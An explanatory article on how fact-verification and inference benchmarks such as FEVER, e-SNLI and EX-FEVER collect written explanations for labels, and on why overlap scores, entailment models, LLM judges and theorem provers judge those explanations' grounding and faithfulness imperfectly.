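# Written explanations in fact-verification benchmarks and how their quality is judged

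## Claims, evidence, labels and the case for asking why

Fact verification is a task in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. A system receives a claim to check and evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage, a table or a web page. It returns a label indicating whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of claims whose correct labels people have worked out. Since 2018 a growing number of benchmarks have also required a written explanation of why the label follows from the evidence.

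Explanations are harder to grade than labels. A system can pick the right label but misread the evidence in its explanation. It can also describe the evidence well in an explanation unrelated to how it picked the label. Researchers working on these benchmarks repeatedly ask how common these problems are and whether the usual scores can detect them.

### How FEVER sets up the task

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), introduced by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), is one of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind and contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims about single facts, using sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered those claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping a name or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence gave each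 claim one of three labels. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label. About 17% of the claims need more than one sentence as evidence. For example, verifying "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" requires one sentence on the riots' location in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, on that county's rank as the most populous in the country.

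The labels resemble those of an older task, natural language inference, in which each example consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a label for the relation between them: entailment, contradiction or neutral (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018). If the evidence is treated as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, entailment corresponds to supported, contradiction to refuted, and neutral to not enough evidence. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2020) use this mapping in *LOREN* and say that it holds "to some extent". It is loosest for the third label. In natural language inference, neutral means that the given premise does not settle the hypothesis. FEVER's annotators chose "not enough info" when nothing in Wikipedia would settle the claim, which a system cannot know from reading five sentences.

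None of these labels means that a claim is true. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, give a more general reason. In many cases the system does not assess the evidence itself, so a label can only show whether the claim coheres with that evidence. Mistakes in the evidence therefore carry over into the labels. Thorne and colleagues found one Wikipedia page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd, so one page supports a claim that the other refutes. Labelling is also stricter than everyday judgement. Under the FEVER guidelines, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, so the label is "not enough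 info".

Thorne and colleagues scored systems in two ways. Label accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right label. The stricter measure, now known as the FEVER score, is a conditional score, which credits a right label only if the evidence given with it is good enough. For a claim with correct label y and annotated evidence sets E₁, …, Eₖ, each a minimal group of sentences that settles the claim, a system returns a label ŷ and a group of sentences Ê. It earns 1 point if ŷ = y and either y is "not enough info" or Ê contains at least one complete Eⱼ. Otherwise it earns 0. The FEVER score is the average over all claims. For the Rodney King claim, a system that returns the sentence about the county's population without the sentence about the riots earns 0. Later shared tasks also used conditional scores for claims checked against the open web.

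The first system built for FEVER searched Wikipedia for five pages, picked five sentences from them and passed these to a classifier. Its label accuracy on the test set was 50.91%, or 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right. The second score is lower than a system would get by answering "not enough info" every time. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that this would score 33.33% on either measure, because the three labels are equally common in the test data.

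Part of the 19-point gap comes from incomplete annotation. The ordinary annotators had found only about 72% of the evidence that more careful annotators found with no time limit. When the FEVER team examined 961 failures by hand, 28.5% had the right label and failed only on the evidence, and in about 22% the system had found evidence that the annotators had missed. The gap also quickly shrank to four points, with the winner of the 2018 competition reaching 68.21% on labels and 64.21% on the FEVER score. However, the FEVER score does not penalize extra sentences, and the runner-up scored 62.52% although only about a fifth of the sentences it returned matched the annotated evidence.

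### What a model can label without reading the evidence

A good FEVER score means that a system retrieved the right sentences and chose the right label, but it doesn't measure whether the system used those sentences to choose the label. The first strong reason to want more than a label came from an experiment that removed the evidence.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model then commonly used for classification, on FEVER's claims alone, without the Wikipedia evidence. It still chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer, and came within 8 points of the competition's leading system, which used the evidence.

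The claims reveal their labels mostly through their wording. Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information, p(w, l) · log(p(l | w) / p(l)), where w is the phrase and l the label. The value is high for phrases that are frequent and occur disproportionately with one label. "Did not" ranked highest for refuted claims. About 83% of its occurrences in the training data are in refuted claims, although these make up only about a fifth of that data. "Yet to", "failed to" and "unable to" show the same pattern. Annotators who have to turn a true sentence into a false one tend to use a negation. Thorne and colleagues had seen this during trials and redesigned the annotation screen to highlight the word "not" and discourage its use, but the pattern evidently persisted.

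A model might also classify claims correctly because it learned the facts from other text. To estimate how much this mattered, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on the claims twice, first with word representations learned from a large body of text and then with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so they conjectured that knowledge of the world was not the main cause.

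They then built a test set on which a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. They started from 239 pairs of claim and evidence, and for each they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact. For example, one pair has the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence of evidence that calls him English, while in the new pair both the claim and the evidence call him American. Each claim is supported by its own evidence, and swapping the evidence between the pairs produces two refuted pairs, so every claim appears once with each label. On this symmetric test set of 956 pairs, the leading competition system scored 58.7%, down from 81.8% on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims. BERT, this time given the evidence as well as the claim, fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

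Two people who labelled a sample of the new pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so the pairs are readable. But the drop doesn't separate models that rely on the word "not" from models that answer from memory, which also fail because much of the invented evidence is false in the real world.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a result close to the 61.7%, with a newer model scoring 61.5% on claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. FEVER was not the first dataset with this problem. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) had already shown that a classifier can label many hypotheses correctly without seeing the premise. A dataset can pass such a test and still be flawed. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes one in which every premise is the name of the correct label. A model that sees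 only the hypotheses can do no better than chance on it, but one that also sees the premises can get everything right without any inference.

Memory matters more with large language models than it did in 2019. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models only the claims from three other benchmarks, with two labels to choose from. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 83%, and adding the correct evidence raised it by 1 to 20 points. The highest figures all come from ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate, and they overstate the models' ability because the per-label results imply that about seven in ten of those claims share one label. On FEVEROUS, where the two labels were balanced, the models got 61% to 64% from the claim alone, which is modestly above chance.

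A more direct test is to remove the evidence a model cites and see whether its label changes. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had models label FEVER claims and cite the sentences they relied on. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A model that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough info". A Llama model with standard fine-tuning started with a label accuracy of 96.18%. It kept about 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion and nearly as much after the fourth.

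This is partly because the fine-tuning data contained no claims labelled "not enough info", so the model had not been taught to give that answer. Without fine-tuning, the same model kept about 56% of its accuracy after one deletion, and GPT-4o-mini kept about 45%, which is lower but still high given that the cited support was gone. Deng and colleagues then trained a version on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, labelling the second "not enough info". That version kept less than 1% of its accuracy after a deletion.

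The scores at the start are the telling part:

| Training of the Llama model | Label accuracy | Right label with at least one correct sentence | Accuracy kept after the first deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 96.18% | 93.87% | about 89% |
| Claims with and without evidence | 95.66% | 94.28% | about 1% |

The models are almost the same on the first two measures but differ greatly in how much they depend on the evidence, and a conditional score does not show this difference.

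A model that writes an explanation can still take its label from the word "not" and then summarize the evidence fairly. But the explanation gives readers a supposed reason for the label, which they can compare with the evidence.

### Why dataset authors ask for explanations

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, describe explanation as a function of fact-checking systems that provides reasons for their predictions. "Reasons" can mean either why the label is right, which is useful to a reader, or what actually led the model to it, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the model's future predictions. The two meanings are easily confused.

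Most dataset authors justify explanations first by their value to readers. Guo and colleagues note that calling a claim false often fails to persuade, and that human fact-checkers have to convince readers of their interpretation of the evidence. *EX-FEVER* (2023), a benchmark with human-written explanations, is meant partly to make systems more credible to users. Augenstein (2021), in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, adds a legal motive, since European Union rules require explanations from models used for decision-making.

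Credibility is a risky goal, though, because a convincing explanation can also make a wrong verdict more believable. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten professional fact-checkers from five continents. They wanted explanations that would let them replicate the check by showing the path of the reasoning, the specific evidence behind it, and what was uncertain or missing. Such an explanation can, and sometimes should, lower a reader's confidence in the verdict.

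People who build fact-checking systems want to find out what went wrong. Chen and colleagues complain that most models don't show which part of a false claim is false. In their example, "Donald Trump won the 2020 election", the person and the event are fine and only "won" is wrong, so someone who knows that can correct the claim by changing one word. Knowing where the error lies also helps with a system's own mistakes. A wrong label may come from a bad search or from a bad reading of good evidence, and the label alone doesn't show which. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) treats retrieval, control of the search and judgement as separate sources of error.

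FEVER systems return evidence sentences along with the label, which Guo and colleagues call a rather weak baseline for meeting these needs. The sentences alone do not show how the system used them, what common knowledge it added, or which steps led to the verdict. For the Rodney King claim, the missing step is just recognizing that two sentences refer to the same county, but when the evidence is a pair of numbers, the missing step can be all the reasoning the claim requires.

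### One claim, three explanations

Suppose a company's annual report gives a net income of 50 million in 2022 and 54 million in 2023, and the claim is that net income rose 12% in 2023. The rise was (54 − 50) / 50, or 8%, so the label is "refuted". The dataset also contains a reference explanation, with which systems' explanations are compared: "Net income rose from 50 million in 2022 to 54 million in 2023, which is 8%, not 12%." Three systems answer "refuted" and give the following explanations.

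- System A: "A gain of 4 million on 50 million is 8%, so the claim overstates the rise."
- System B: "Net income fell from 54 million in 2022 to 50 million in 2023, so it did not rise 12%."
- System C: "Net income rose from 50 million in 2022 to 54 million in 2023, which is 4%, not 12%."

A is correct. B reverses the years. C copies the reference but changes one figure, treating a gain of 4 million as a gain of 4%.

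The easiest way to grade these texts is with a word-overlap score, which counts the words or phrases that an explanation shares with the reference. BLEU mainly measures how much of the system's text occurs in the reference, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference the system reproduced. METEOR can also match word stems and synonyms. A simple overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts, so identical wording scores 1. The reference has 18 words, counting each number or percentage as one.

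| Explanation | Words | Shared with reference | Single-word score | Score on two-word phrases | Right reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.13 | Yes |
| B | 19 | 14 | 0.76 | 0.46 | No |
| C | 18 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.88 | No |

The score ranks the explanations in reverse order of quality. The figure that decides the matter is one word in eighteen, and it gets the same weight as "which". The example is contrived, and across a large dataset better explanations may well share more words with their references, but it shows that the score does not account for how much each word matters. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) calls ROUGE and BLEU insufficient for the output of large language models. In *AVERITEC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) chose METEOR over ROUGE because METEOR agrees well with human judgements of similarity. But C is very similar to the reference,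 so a metric that tracks similarity well would still score it highly.

All three systems have the correct label, so label accuracy cannot distinguish them. A conditional score cannot either, if each system returned the two figures from the report. Only A is grounded, meaning that the evidence supports what the explanation says. (Some papers call this "faithful", but that word is better kept for a different quality.) C is plausible, at least to a hurried reader, because it has the correct income for both years and the form of a proper calculation, and few people will divide 4 by 50 to check it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, so an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is right.

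Two kinds of tool can test grounding without relying on shared wording. An entailment model is a classifier trained on natural language inference. Given the report's figures as the premise and an explanation as the hypothesis, it estimates whether the explanation follows from the figures, contradicts them or is neutral to them. It should catch a contradiction like B, but C is harder because the model would have to do the division. Such models can also perform poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on. In the original FEVER experiments, a model trained on a general inference dataset labelled only 38.5% of claims correctly when given the right sentences, while the same design trained on FEVER reached 80.8%. Newer models are much stronger, but unfamiliar text may still make an entailment model less reliable as a grader.

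An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade another system's output. Its prompt may contain the claim, the evidence, the explanation, a reference and criteria. It can do arithmetic and accept a correct explanation in unfamiliar words, so it has a fair chance of ranking A first. Its grades still contain errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research and coding tasks and found substantial noise in their verdicts on fine-grained criteria. Weaker judges were also highly sensitive to prompt wording.

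The remaining quality, faithfulness, is whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its label. No one can judge this from the text alone. Suppose system A had learned from its training data that claims of double-digit growth are usually refuted, chose its label on that basis, and wrote the sentence about 4 million afterwards. Its explanation would be grounded and plausible but unfaithful. If system C really did treat a gain of 4 million as 4%, and chose "refuted" because 4 is not 12, its explanation would be faithful even though the arithmetic in it is wrong.

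Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to how a model works, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-provided answers, because these reflect what people think the model should do. A system trained to imitate human explanations will tend to write plausible ones, but they may not be faithful. A benefit to users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights don't show how the system works.

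To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change something and see whether the model's answer changes. Deng and colleagues did this by deleting the sentences the model had cited. If the model gives the same label without those sentences, the label did not depend on them.

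## e-SNLI and EX-FEVER: people write the reason for a label

The first large collection of written reasons for labels came from natural language inference, where the premise corresponds to the evidence and the hypothesis to the claim. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to explain the labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each premise is a photo caption, for which earlier workers had written one hypothesis that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that is neutral.

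As in FEVER, the wording often reveals the label. A model that saw only SNLI's hypotheses labelled 67% of them correctly, helped by words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", which occur mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues expected that a model could get a label from such a word, but not a correct reason for the label. They asked for explanations in ordinary sentences instead of formal logic because users can read them and crowd workers can write them without learning a notation.

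### How the workers wrote explanations

Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and had to explain why the label was right. Workers first highlighted the words that mattered. For entailment, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction, at least one in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, to keep them from confusing it with the premise. They then wrote an explanation that used at least half of the highlighted words.

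An explanation of an entailment had to cover every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, while one reason was enough for a neutral or contradiction label. Camburu and colleagues also wanted explanations that made sense without the sentence pair, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

The web form rejected explanations of fewer than three words and exact copies of either sentence, but workers could still satisfy it by joining the two sentences with a stock phrase. Take the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", which contradict each other. The dataset's explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." An empty explanation would be "It can either be an adult dressed in black holds a stick or an adult is walking away,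 empty-handed", because the same wording fits any contradiction without explaining it. Camburu and colleagues listed the common templates of this kind, searched the dataset for close matches, and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. Kumar and Talukdar, who later trained a model called *NILE* (2020) on the dataset, also dropped every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or hypothesis, which left about 532,000 of roughly 550,000.

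Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand, scoring an explanation k/n if it gave k of the n required reasons. They reported an error rate of 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. (The three rates average 12%, and SNLI's labels are about equally common, so the overall figure looks a little low.) Entailment was hardest partly because workers often stopped after one reason. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also only leaves out some words of the premise, so there is little to explain.

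The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The three explanations let researchers compare a system's wording with more than one person's and measure how much people's wording differs.

### Label first or explanation first

Camburu and colleagues built two kinds of model from recurrent networks, the standard design for text before today's language models. In the first design, which they called PredictAndExplain, the model chooses a label and then justifies it:

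1. An encoder turns the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v.
2. A classifier chooses a label from the combined features [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v], where ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element.
3. A text generator takes the same features, with the chosen label as its first word, and writes an explanation.

Both parts train together on the loss αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation. The researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation set.

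The second design, ExplainThenPredict, reverses the order:

1. A text generator reads the premise and hypothesis and writes an explanation without seeing any label.
2. A separately trained classifier reads only the explanation and chooses the label.

The second design had two versions, one with attention, which lets the generator look back at individual words of the input. The researchers read and graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs.

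| Model | Label accuracy | Explanations judged correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – | – |
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% | 22.40 |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% | 24.14 |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 27.58 |

Adding explanations to the label-first model lowered its accuracy by almost nothing, but about two thirds of the explanations were wrong, excluding the 20 pairs where the label was wrong. Explaining first lowered label accuracy by a little over two points and produced many more correct explanations.

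The models differed in more than whether they explained before answering, so the experiment can't show that explaining first improves reasoning. The researchers selected the label-first model for its label accuracy and the explanation-first models for how well they predicted the wording of human explanations. The explanation-first models also had a larger generator, which wasn't trained jointly with a classifier. Adding attention alone raised the result by 14 points without changing the order. With 100 pairs, chance can move a percentage by about ten points either way.

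A separate test supports the idea that shortcuts help with labels more than with reasons. When Camburu and colleagues hid the premises, a network still got 66 of the same 100 labels right, but another trained to write explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. They describe explanations as about ten times harder to get from shortcuts, which overstates the effect because these networks found explanations hard anyway. The label-first model, which saw both sentences, got 80 labels right and scored about 28 for its explanations. Hiding the premise still lowered the explanation score much more, by about three quarters, compared with about a sixth for the number of correct labels.

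Accuracy also fell less for labels than for explanations on unfamiliar text. Without further training, the label-first model got 57% of labels right on MultiNLI, a dataset with many genres of writing and speech. In a sample of 100 pairs, only 1.92% of the explanations given with correct labels were themselves correct, and most of the rest were nonsense or off topic.

Camburu and colleagues found BLEU unreliable for judging explanations and relied on human grading instead. When they scored one human explanation of each test pair against the other two, the BLEU score was 22.51. The best model scored higher, at 27.58, even though a third of its explanations were wrong. Five years later, *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) still described comparing 50 to 100 explanations by hand as the usual practice.

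Better models raised the scores but still produced empty explanations. In *E-BART*, Brand, Roitero and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BART, a language model that reads one text and generates another, to produce a label and an explanation together. The fine-tuned model reached 90.1% label accuracy and a BLEU score of 32.70 on e-SNLI. Yet both of the e-SNLI explanations they print follow templates that Camburu and colleagues had tried to remove from the data. One calls the premise "a rephrasing of" the hypothesis, and the other joins the two sentences with "Just because" and "does not mean".

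In the explanation-first design, the classifier predicts the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues argued that this gives more reason to trust that a right label has the right reasons behind it. However, the design doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful, because the generator receives both sentences and could infer the label from a word like "sleeping", then write something worded like a contradiction. The classifier would need only to recognize that wording. Given human explanations alone, it chose the right label 96.83% of the time, and many of those explanations follow patterns specific to one label.

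For example, one premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is "A man is eating pb and j". One of the models wrote that a person cannot look at "a medical and a book at the same time". The explanation is wrong, but "cannot" and "at the same time" are enough to suggest a contradiction, which is the right label. So the label depends on the text of the explanation, but not necessarily on the reason it gives.

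### Contradictory explanations for related inputs

A model that bases an explanation on a general fact, such as that snowboarding happens outdoors, should not state the opposite when the question changes slightly. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019), Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues looked for such reversals in the explanation-first model with attention.

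They took an explanation the model had given and altered it to contradict the original. Sometimes they deleted "not". Otherwise they moved its content into another label's template, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". A second network, trained to generate hypotheses from explanations, then produced a new hypothesis likely to lead the model to the altered explanation. They gave the original model the same premise with this new hypothesis, and counted a contradiction only if its explanation matched one of the altered explanations word for word.

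For a premise about a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair, the model labelled "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". For the same premise, it labelled "The guy is outside" as contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside".

Starting from the 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.51% of the test set. This is the success rate of one deliberate search, not the rate at which ordinary users would run into contradictions. The researchers found none when they searched by hand. On the other hand, the exact-match rule misses any contradiction that is worded differently, and the researchers had done little to optimize the search.

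A contradiction also does not show which part of the model failed. At least one explanation may misdescribe how the model chose its label, or both may be faithful and the model used opposite facts on the two occasions. In the explanation-first design, a reversed explanation usually changes the label too, because the explanation is the classifier's only input. The snowboarding labels may therefore follow quite directly from the two explanations, one of which is absurd.

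### Are the reference explanations sound?

All these models learned from human explanations, and a word-overlap score treats the human version as correct. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) checked that assumption in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* by auditing e-SNLI and two sets of science questions, QASC and WorldTree.

The study used only entailment pairs from e-SNLI. It drew random samples repeatedly and kept the one whose verb frequencies best matched those of the whole dataset. For each pair, it treated the premise and the explanation together as the premises of an argument, translated everything into first-order logic, and checked whether the hypothesis followed. Two annotators, both active researchers in the field, then put each argument into one of five categories.

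| Category | Meaning | Share of e-SNLI sample |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | The conclusion follows and needs every premise | 31.37% |
| Valid but redundant | The conclusion follows, but some premises are unnecessary | 31.37% |
| Missing plausible premise | A reasonable extra premise would make it valid | 17.65% |
| Logical error | For example, it confuses "some" with "all" | 9.80% |
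| No discernible argument | No simple repair is available | 9.80% |

A valid and useful explanation is "A violin is an instrument", which connects the premise that a woman is playing the violin with the hypothesis that she is playing an instrument. A redundant explanation nearly repeats the premise that four people are bandaging a head wound and the hypothesis that people are bandaging an injured head.

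Overall, 37.25% of the e-SNLI arguments were invalid, compared with 61.23% for WorldTree and 74.51% for QASC. The paper's headline finding that most explanations are invalid comes from the average of the three, 57.66%, and isn't true of e-SNLI by itself.

The e-SNLI figure is also less precise than it looks. Valentino and colleagues report a sample size of 100, but their percentages match counts out of 51 (16, 16, 9, 5 and 5). With 51 examples, the true share of invalid arguments could plausibly be from about a quarter to a half. Only 20 examples from each dataset were labelled by both annotators, who agreed on the category for 75% of those from e-SNLI.

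An explanation can be good even if its argument is invalid. People leave out what they expect a reader to know, and nearly half of the invalid e-SNLI explanations only need an obvious premise to become valid. The other invalid explanations, a fifth of the sample, are more worrying. The redundant explanations are also worrying, because a model trained on them learns to repeat the hypothesis. Fewer than a third of the explanations were both valid and useful.

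An explanation can also become wrong when someone changes the evidence. SNLI-VE replaced SNLI's captions with the photographs they describe and kept the old labels. But a photograph shows more than its caption, so a hypothesis labelled neutral because the caption left it open may be clearly true or false in the picture. As a result, about 31% of the neutral labels were wrong, compared with about 1% of the others.

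For *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020), three workers relabeled each neutral pair in the validation and test sets and explained their choices. One pair in every ten was a hidden test with a known answer, and workers could submit a batch only if they got it right. The researchers then removed the roughly 5% of pairs that received three different labels. Only 62% of the originally neutral pairs stayed neutral. In a sample of 150, the error rate had fallen to 12%, and two thirds of the remaining errors involved ambiguous pairs, such as those with a hypothesis about someone's feelings.

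The old explanations fitted the photographs even less well than the labels did. Among correctly labelled pairs, Do and colleagues judged only 57% of the e-SNLI explanations relevant to the image. One caption describes an Asian man cooking in his apartment, and the explanation for "An Asian man is cooking" is "Cooking in his apartment is cooking". That makes some sense next to the caption but is useless to someone looking at the photograph. The new explanations scored 83.5% for relevance.

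The correction barely changed the benchmark's main score. The same model scored 73.02% on the old test set and 73.18% on the corrected one. For the corrected set, Do and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy over the three labels because neutral pairs had become rarer. The training set kept its old labels and explanations, so models still learned from the errors. Members of the team updated the dataset again in 2021.

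### Checking explanations with a theorem prover

Translating explanations into logic by hand takes trained people and a lot of time. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) used a large language model to translate the explanations and Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies formal proofs, to check them. An explanation E passes if the premise p and E together entail the hypothesis h, written p ∪ E ⊨ h.

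In the violin example, the premise becomes a list of facts: x is a woman, y is a violin, and there is a playing event with x as the agent and y as the thing played. The explanation becomes the rule ∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x)). The prover can derive from the facts and the rule that a woman is playing an instrument. Without the rule, the proof fails because none of the facts link violins to instruments, even though the conclusion is obvious to a person.

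When a proof fails, the language model receives the failed step, rewrites the explanation and tries again, for up to ten rounds. With GPT-4, 36% of e-SNLI explanations passed at first and 84% passed by the end. The 84% includes explanations that GPT-4 rewrote, so it doesn't measure the quality of what the crowd workers wrote.

The 36% is not a clean measure of the workers' explanations either. The hand audit had found 63% of e-SNLI arguments valid, and Quan and colleagues sampled their examples the same way. Some of the first failures came from syntax errors in the translation, which stopped the prover before it could test the argument. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models in the old system and in an improved one, using 100 e-SNLI examples. The initial pass rate ranged from 13% to 41%. The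 choice of translating model should not affect whether a valid explanation passes, so most of that spread reflects the quality of the translations.

The improved system parses each sentence's grammar before translating it and gives the language model more detailed feedback. Its best final pass rate on e-SNLI was 95%, with DeepSeek-V3. With the same model, the rate was 90% on QASC and 73% on WorldTree, where explanations can be up to 16 sentences long.

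A successful proof can still rest on a bad translation. If a model turns "some animals are mammals" into "all animals are mammals", the prover accepts the rule and may prove more with it. Contradictory rules are worse, because they let the prover prove anything. The 2025 system tests for them by trying to prove "False" from the translated explanation. To catch wrong quantifiers like "all", it relies on a language model to compare the rule with common knowledge. When Quan and colleagues removed that step, DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate on e-SNLI rose from 95% to 96%, even though people who inspected a sample of the translations found wrong quantifiers in 16% of them, up from 10%.

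A prover also doesn't check whether an explanation is true. In the 2024 experiments, one repaired QASC explanation included the statement that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. People found such errors in about 2% of the QASC explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repaired, and none in e-SNLI.

To use this method in fact verification, researchers would also have to translate the evidence and write out all the background knowledge that readers normally supply. The experiments above cover only cases where the conclusion should follow. For a refuted claim, the prover could try to derive the claim's negation. The label "not enough evidence" is harder to handle, because a failed proof might mean that the evidence is insufficient or that the translation was poor.

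### From entailment to fact verification

The first large-scale attempt to add explanations to FEVER used a machine to write them. Stammbach and Ash built e-FEVER in 2020 from 67,687 FEVER claims. Their system retrieved evidence from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, given a few examples, summarized it in relation to the claim. For almost a fifth of the 50,000 training claims, GPT-3 classified the evidence as insufficient and returned a fixed "null" explanation.

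Machine-written reference explanations are easy to produce, but they can be worse than the explanations they are used to grade. Brand and colleagues, who trained E-BART on e-FEVER, give the example claim "Janet Leigh was incapable of writing". GPT-3's reference explanation is "Janet Leigh was capable of writing", which only denies the claim. E-BART's explanation is "Janet Leigh wrote four books between 1984 and 2002, including two novels", which gives the evidence. The two explanations share only her name, so the overlap score used earlier for the net income example would be 0.22.

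On the claims with real explanations, E-BART got 78.2% of labels right and scored 73.6 on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. The ROUGE-1 score mostly measures how well one model imitates another. E-BART correctly labelled the claim that CBS aired the sitcom *The Millers* as supported, but its explanation first stated that the show aired on CBS, then added that the evidence "does not say whether it was the network that aired it".

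Brand and colleagues tested whether producing the label and explanation in one model makes them more consistent. They trained a third model to predict the label from the claim and explanation, then compared its prediction with the original label. The two matched for 86.8% of claims with the joint model and 85.8% with separate models. They acknowledge that this small difference is not conclusive.

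*EX-FEVER* returned to human writers and used claims that require longer reasoning. Its 61,265 claims each draw on two or three linked Wikipedia articles, and the three labels are about equally common. To write a supported claim, annotators took a sentence from one article and replaced a name with a description from another. They then altered the claim to make a refuted version, usually by swapping a name or reversing a comparison. The guidelines discouraged adding "not" because researchers had found shortcuts in earlier datasets.

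The explanation follows the reasoning from article to article. One supported claim is that an American label owned by Sony re-released John Mayer's debut EP. Its explanation has three steps: the EP is *Inside Wants Out*, Columbia Records re-released it, and Sony Music Entertainment owns Columbia. For a refuted claim, the annotator also had to point out the error, such as that a Queen album came out on "21 November 1975, not 21 December 1975". A second group of workers reviewed the submissions and sent back inadequate ones.

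Explanations for the third label are much less informative. For two-article claims with this label, annotators wrote something unrelated to the articles, and the explanation states that there is no information showing it. These claims make up nearly a fifth of the dataset. There may be little else to write about them, but a system can produce the explanation by copying the claim after a stock opening.

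EX-FEVER's own system writes the explanation before choosing a label. It retrieves five articles, BART summarizes them as an explanation, and BERT chooses a label from the claim and that explanation. EX-FEVER tested two ways of retrieving articles. It also gave GPT-3.5 the correct articles and prompted it to answer a sample of 1,000 claims.

| System | Articles | ROUGE-1 | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
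| BART and BERT, single search | Retrieved | 46.88 | 67.65% |
| BART and BERT, step-by-step search | Retrieved | 54.88 | 73.34% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | Correct ones supplied | 52.28 | 47.92% |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | Correct ones supplied | 59.98 | 58.69% |

GPT-3.5 with three examples had the highest overlap score, yet it got four in ten labels wrong. The team concluded that the model was better at explaining than at predicting labels. But the score may be high because most of a reference explanation in EX-FEVER summarizes the articles, so a model with the correct articles can reproduce much of it without comparing them with the claim. The few words that decide the label, such as "not 21 December", hardly affect the score. The team acknowledges that ROUGE is insufficient, though mainly because it can penalize a good explanation that is worded differently from the reference.

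Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its labels barely changed its accuracy. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 47.91% when it gave only a label and 47.92% when it also gave an explanation. The prompt asked for the label first, so the explanation could not improve it.

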